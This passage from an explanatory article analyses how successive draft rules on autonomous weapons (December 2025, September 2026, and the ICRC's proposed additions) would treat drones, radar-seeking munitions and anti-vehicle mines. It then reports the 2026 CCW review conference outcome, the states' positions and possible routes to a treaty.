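If states made each version binding as written, these would be the results for a target-agnostic drone, a loitering munition that seeks only radars, and an anti-vehicle mine.

| Weapon | December 2025 text | September 2026 text | September text with the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-agnostic drone | Restricted, with a recommendation that would rule it out | Restricted | Banned |
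| Radar-seeking munition | Restricted | Restricted, but untouched if people have picked the particular radar | Restricted to military radars |
| Anti-vehicle mine, if the definition covers mines | Restricted, with a recommendation it could rarely meet | Restricted | Unusable wherever civilian vehicles might set it off |
| Anti-vehicle mine, if states exclude mines | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

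Under the December text, nobody could lawfully send the drone over a village, because the user could not limit its effects as the law requires. Over an emptied front line, the user could claim to have met that requirement. The measure on military objects would still count against the flight, since the drone attacks people and any vehicle it finds. The September text drops that measure, so the flight's legality would depend mostly on the user's claim about the area. Only the ICRC's prohibition would rule out the flight regardless of who was there.

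The radar-seeking munition does reasonably well under every version. A military radar is a military objective by nature, and a person walking past does not match the munition's profile. Limits on area and time would still matter, because even an accurate strike may kill civilians next to the radar. The user would also have to keep the munition from attacking an airport's radar. The September definition leaves a gap. If planners pick a particular radar and the munition then searches for it all day, the rules no longer apply, although someone may have parked the radar beside a school since the launch. The general law on attacks would still apply.

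Whether the draft rules would affect anti-vehicle mines depends almost entirely on whether states exclude mines from them. If they don't, the September text would add a general duty to limit the duration and effects of an anti-vehicle mine, which an army could probably meet by using a self-deactivating mine on a guarded road. The ICRC's proposed prohibition on targeting people would not ban the mine, since a vehicle sets it off. But the ICRC would also restrict targets to military objectives by nature, so an army could use the mine only where no civilian vehicle was likely to drive. The ICRC's additions would restrict anti-vehicle mines far more than the negotiators of 1997 were willing to.

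### A text by 2028, its legal force undecided

Before the September session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. The experts then recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

Governments proposed rival timetables ahead of that conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Their proposal named no particular prohibitions and would build on the experts' elements, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee dealing with the issue, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty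 talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that this slower schedule would still have produced a "draft protocol". On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

The review conference kept Schialer's end date but dropped the commitment to a protocol. On 21 November it gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. By then Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear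 and immediate mandate for a treaty.

Differences between the American and Russian positions could matter over those two years. In September the United States praised the experts' definition and their work on human control. It asked for a mandate of several years, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about military practice. In November it favoured voluntary norms. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. At the conference it raised procedural objections. The United States might therefore accept detailed guidance that Russia would consider unnecessary, but neither has agreed to be bound by such guidance.

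Ukraine, whose drone makers have supplied much of the evidence for this debate, supported the draft in August but warned that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' willingness to accept it. Ukraine also wanted the draft's wording to reflect realistic uses in war.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, as Canada and its allies did over mines, and negotiate where no single government has a veto. The vote of 29 October suggests that many states would join them. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and other states also want to stay in the CCW. South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations, warned that splitting the talks would deepen divisions, and South Korea wants all the major states in the process. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include the ICRC's prohibition in full, but it would probably not bind the armies most likely to fly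 target-agnostic drones.

Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the CCW as another possibility. It lets any party propose a new protocol on weapons that the existing ones do not cover, and obliges the UN to call a conference if a majority of the parties agree. The CCW has 128 parties, so 65 would be enough. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 as ready to negotiate, but they have not necessarily agreed to use Article 8. The conference could also fail to adopt anything, because the parties usually decide by consensus. Article 8 is another reason to exclude mines from the new instrument, since an existing CCW protocol already covers them.
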